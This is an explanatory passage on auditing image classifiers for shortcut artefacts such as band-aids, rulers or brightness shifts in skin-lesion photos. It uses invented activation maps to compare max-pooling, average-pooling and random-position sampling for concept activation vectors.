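A brightness shift changes every pixel, including those that show the disease, so Pahde and colleagues did not use mask-based methods to correct it. Brightness still had a clear direction in the network, since its CAV had an average precision of at least 0.97 in every layer they tested.

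### What pooling keeps

Max-pooling and average-pooling both discard position, but they preserve different information about an artefact's strength and size. Here are three invented activation maps with 14 by 14 cells:

| Activation map | Largest value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at 8, the rest at 0 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 49 cells at 8, the rest at 0 | 8 | 2 |
| One cell at 8, the rest at 0, then every cell raised by 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.54 |

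Max-pooling gives the same result for a small patch and one that covers a quarter of the image. Its result also barely changes with the slight shift across the whole map, even though that shift makes the average thirteen times as large. Max-pooling works for a concept as small as a band-aid, but an auditor who suspects differences in brightness or colour should also try average-pooling.

Dey and colleagues avoid pooling by sampling the activations at one random position in each image. This works for patterns that occur throughout many images, such as edges, but it would often miss a small artefact. If a band-aid affects four of the 196 positions in a map, the sampled position would be one of those four in only about 2% of the photographs with a band-aid.

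Pooling over channels instead of positions preserves where a response occurs but not which neuron produced it. Keeping the full set of maps preserves both, but a ruler at the top of the image and a ruler at the side then count as different.

Sometimes a lesion's position in the image is the artefact. Suppose one clinic centres every mole in the photograph, while another, which treats more melanomas, often leaves the lesion near the edge. A network could learn to associate off-centre lesions with melanoma. Comparing the unpooled maps could reveal this, but comparing pooled profiles would do so only if some neuron responded specifically to lesions near the edge.
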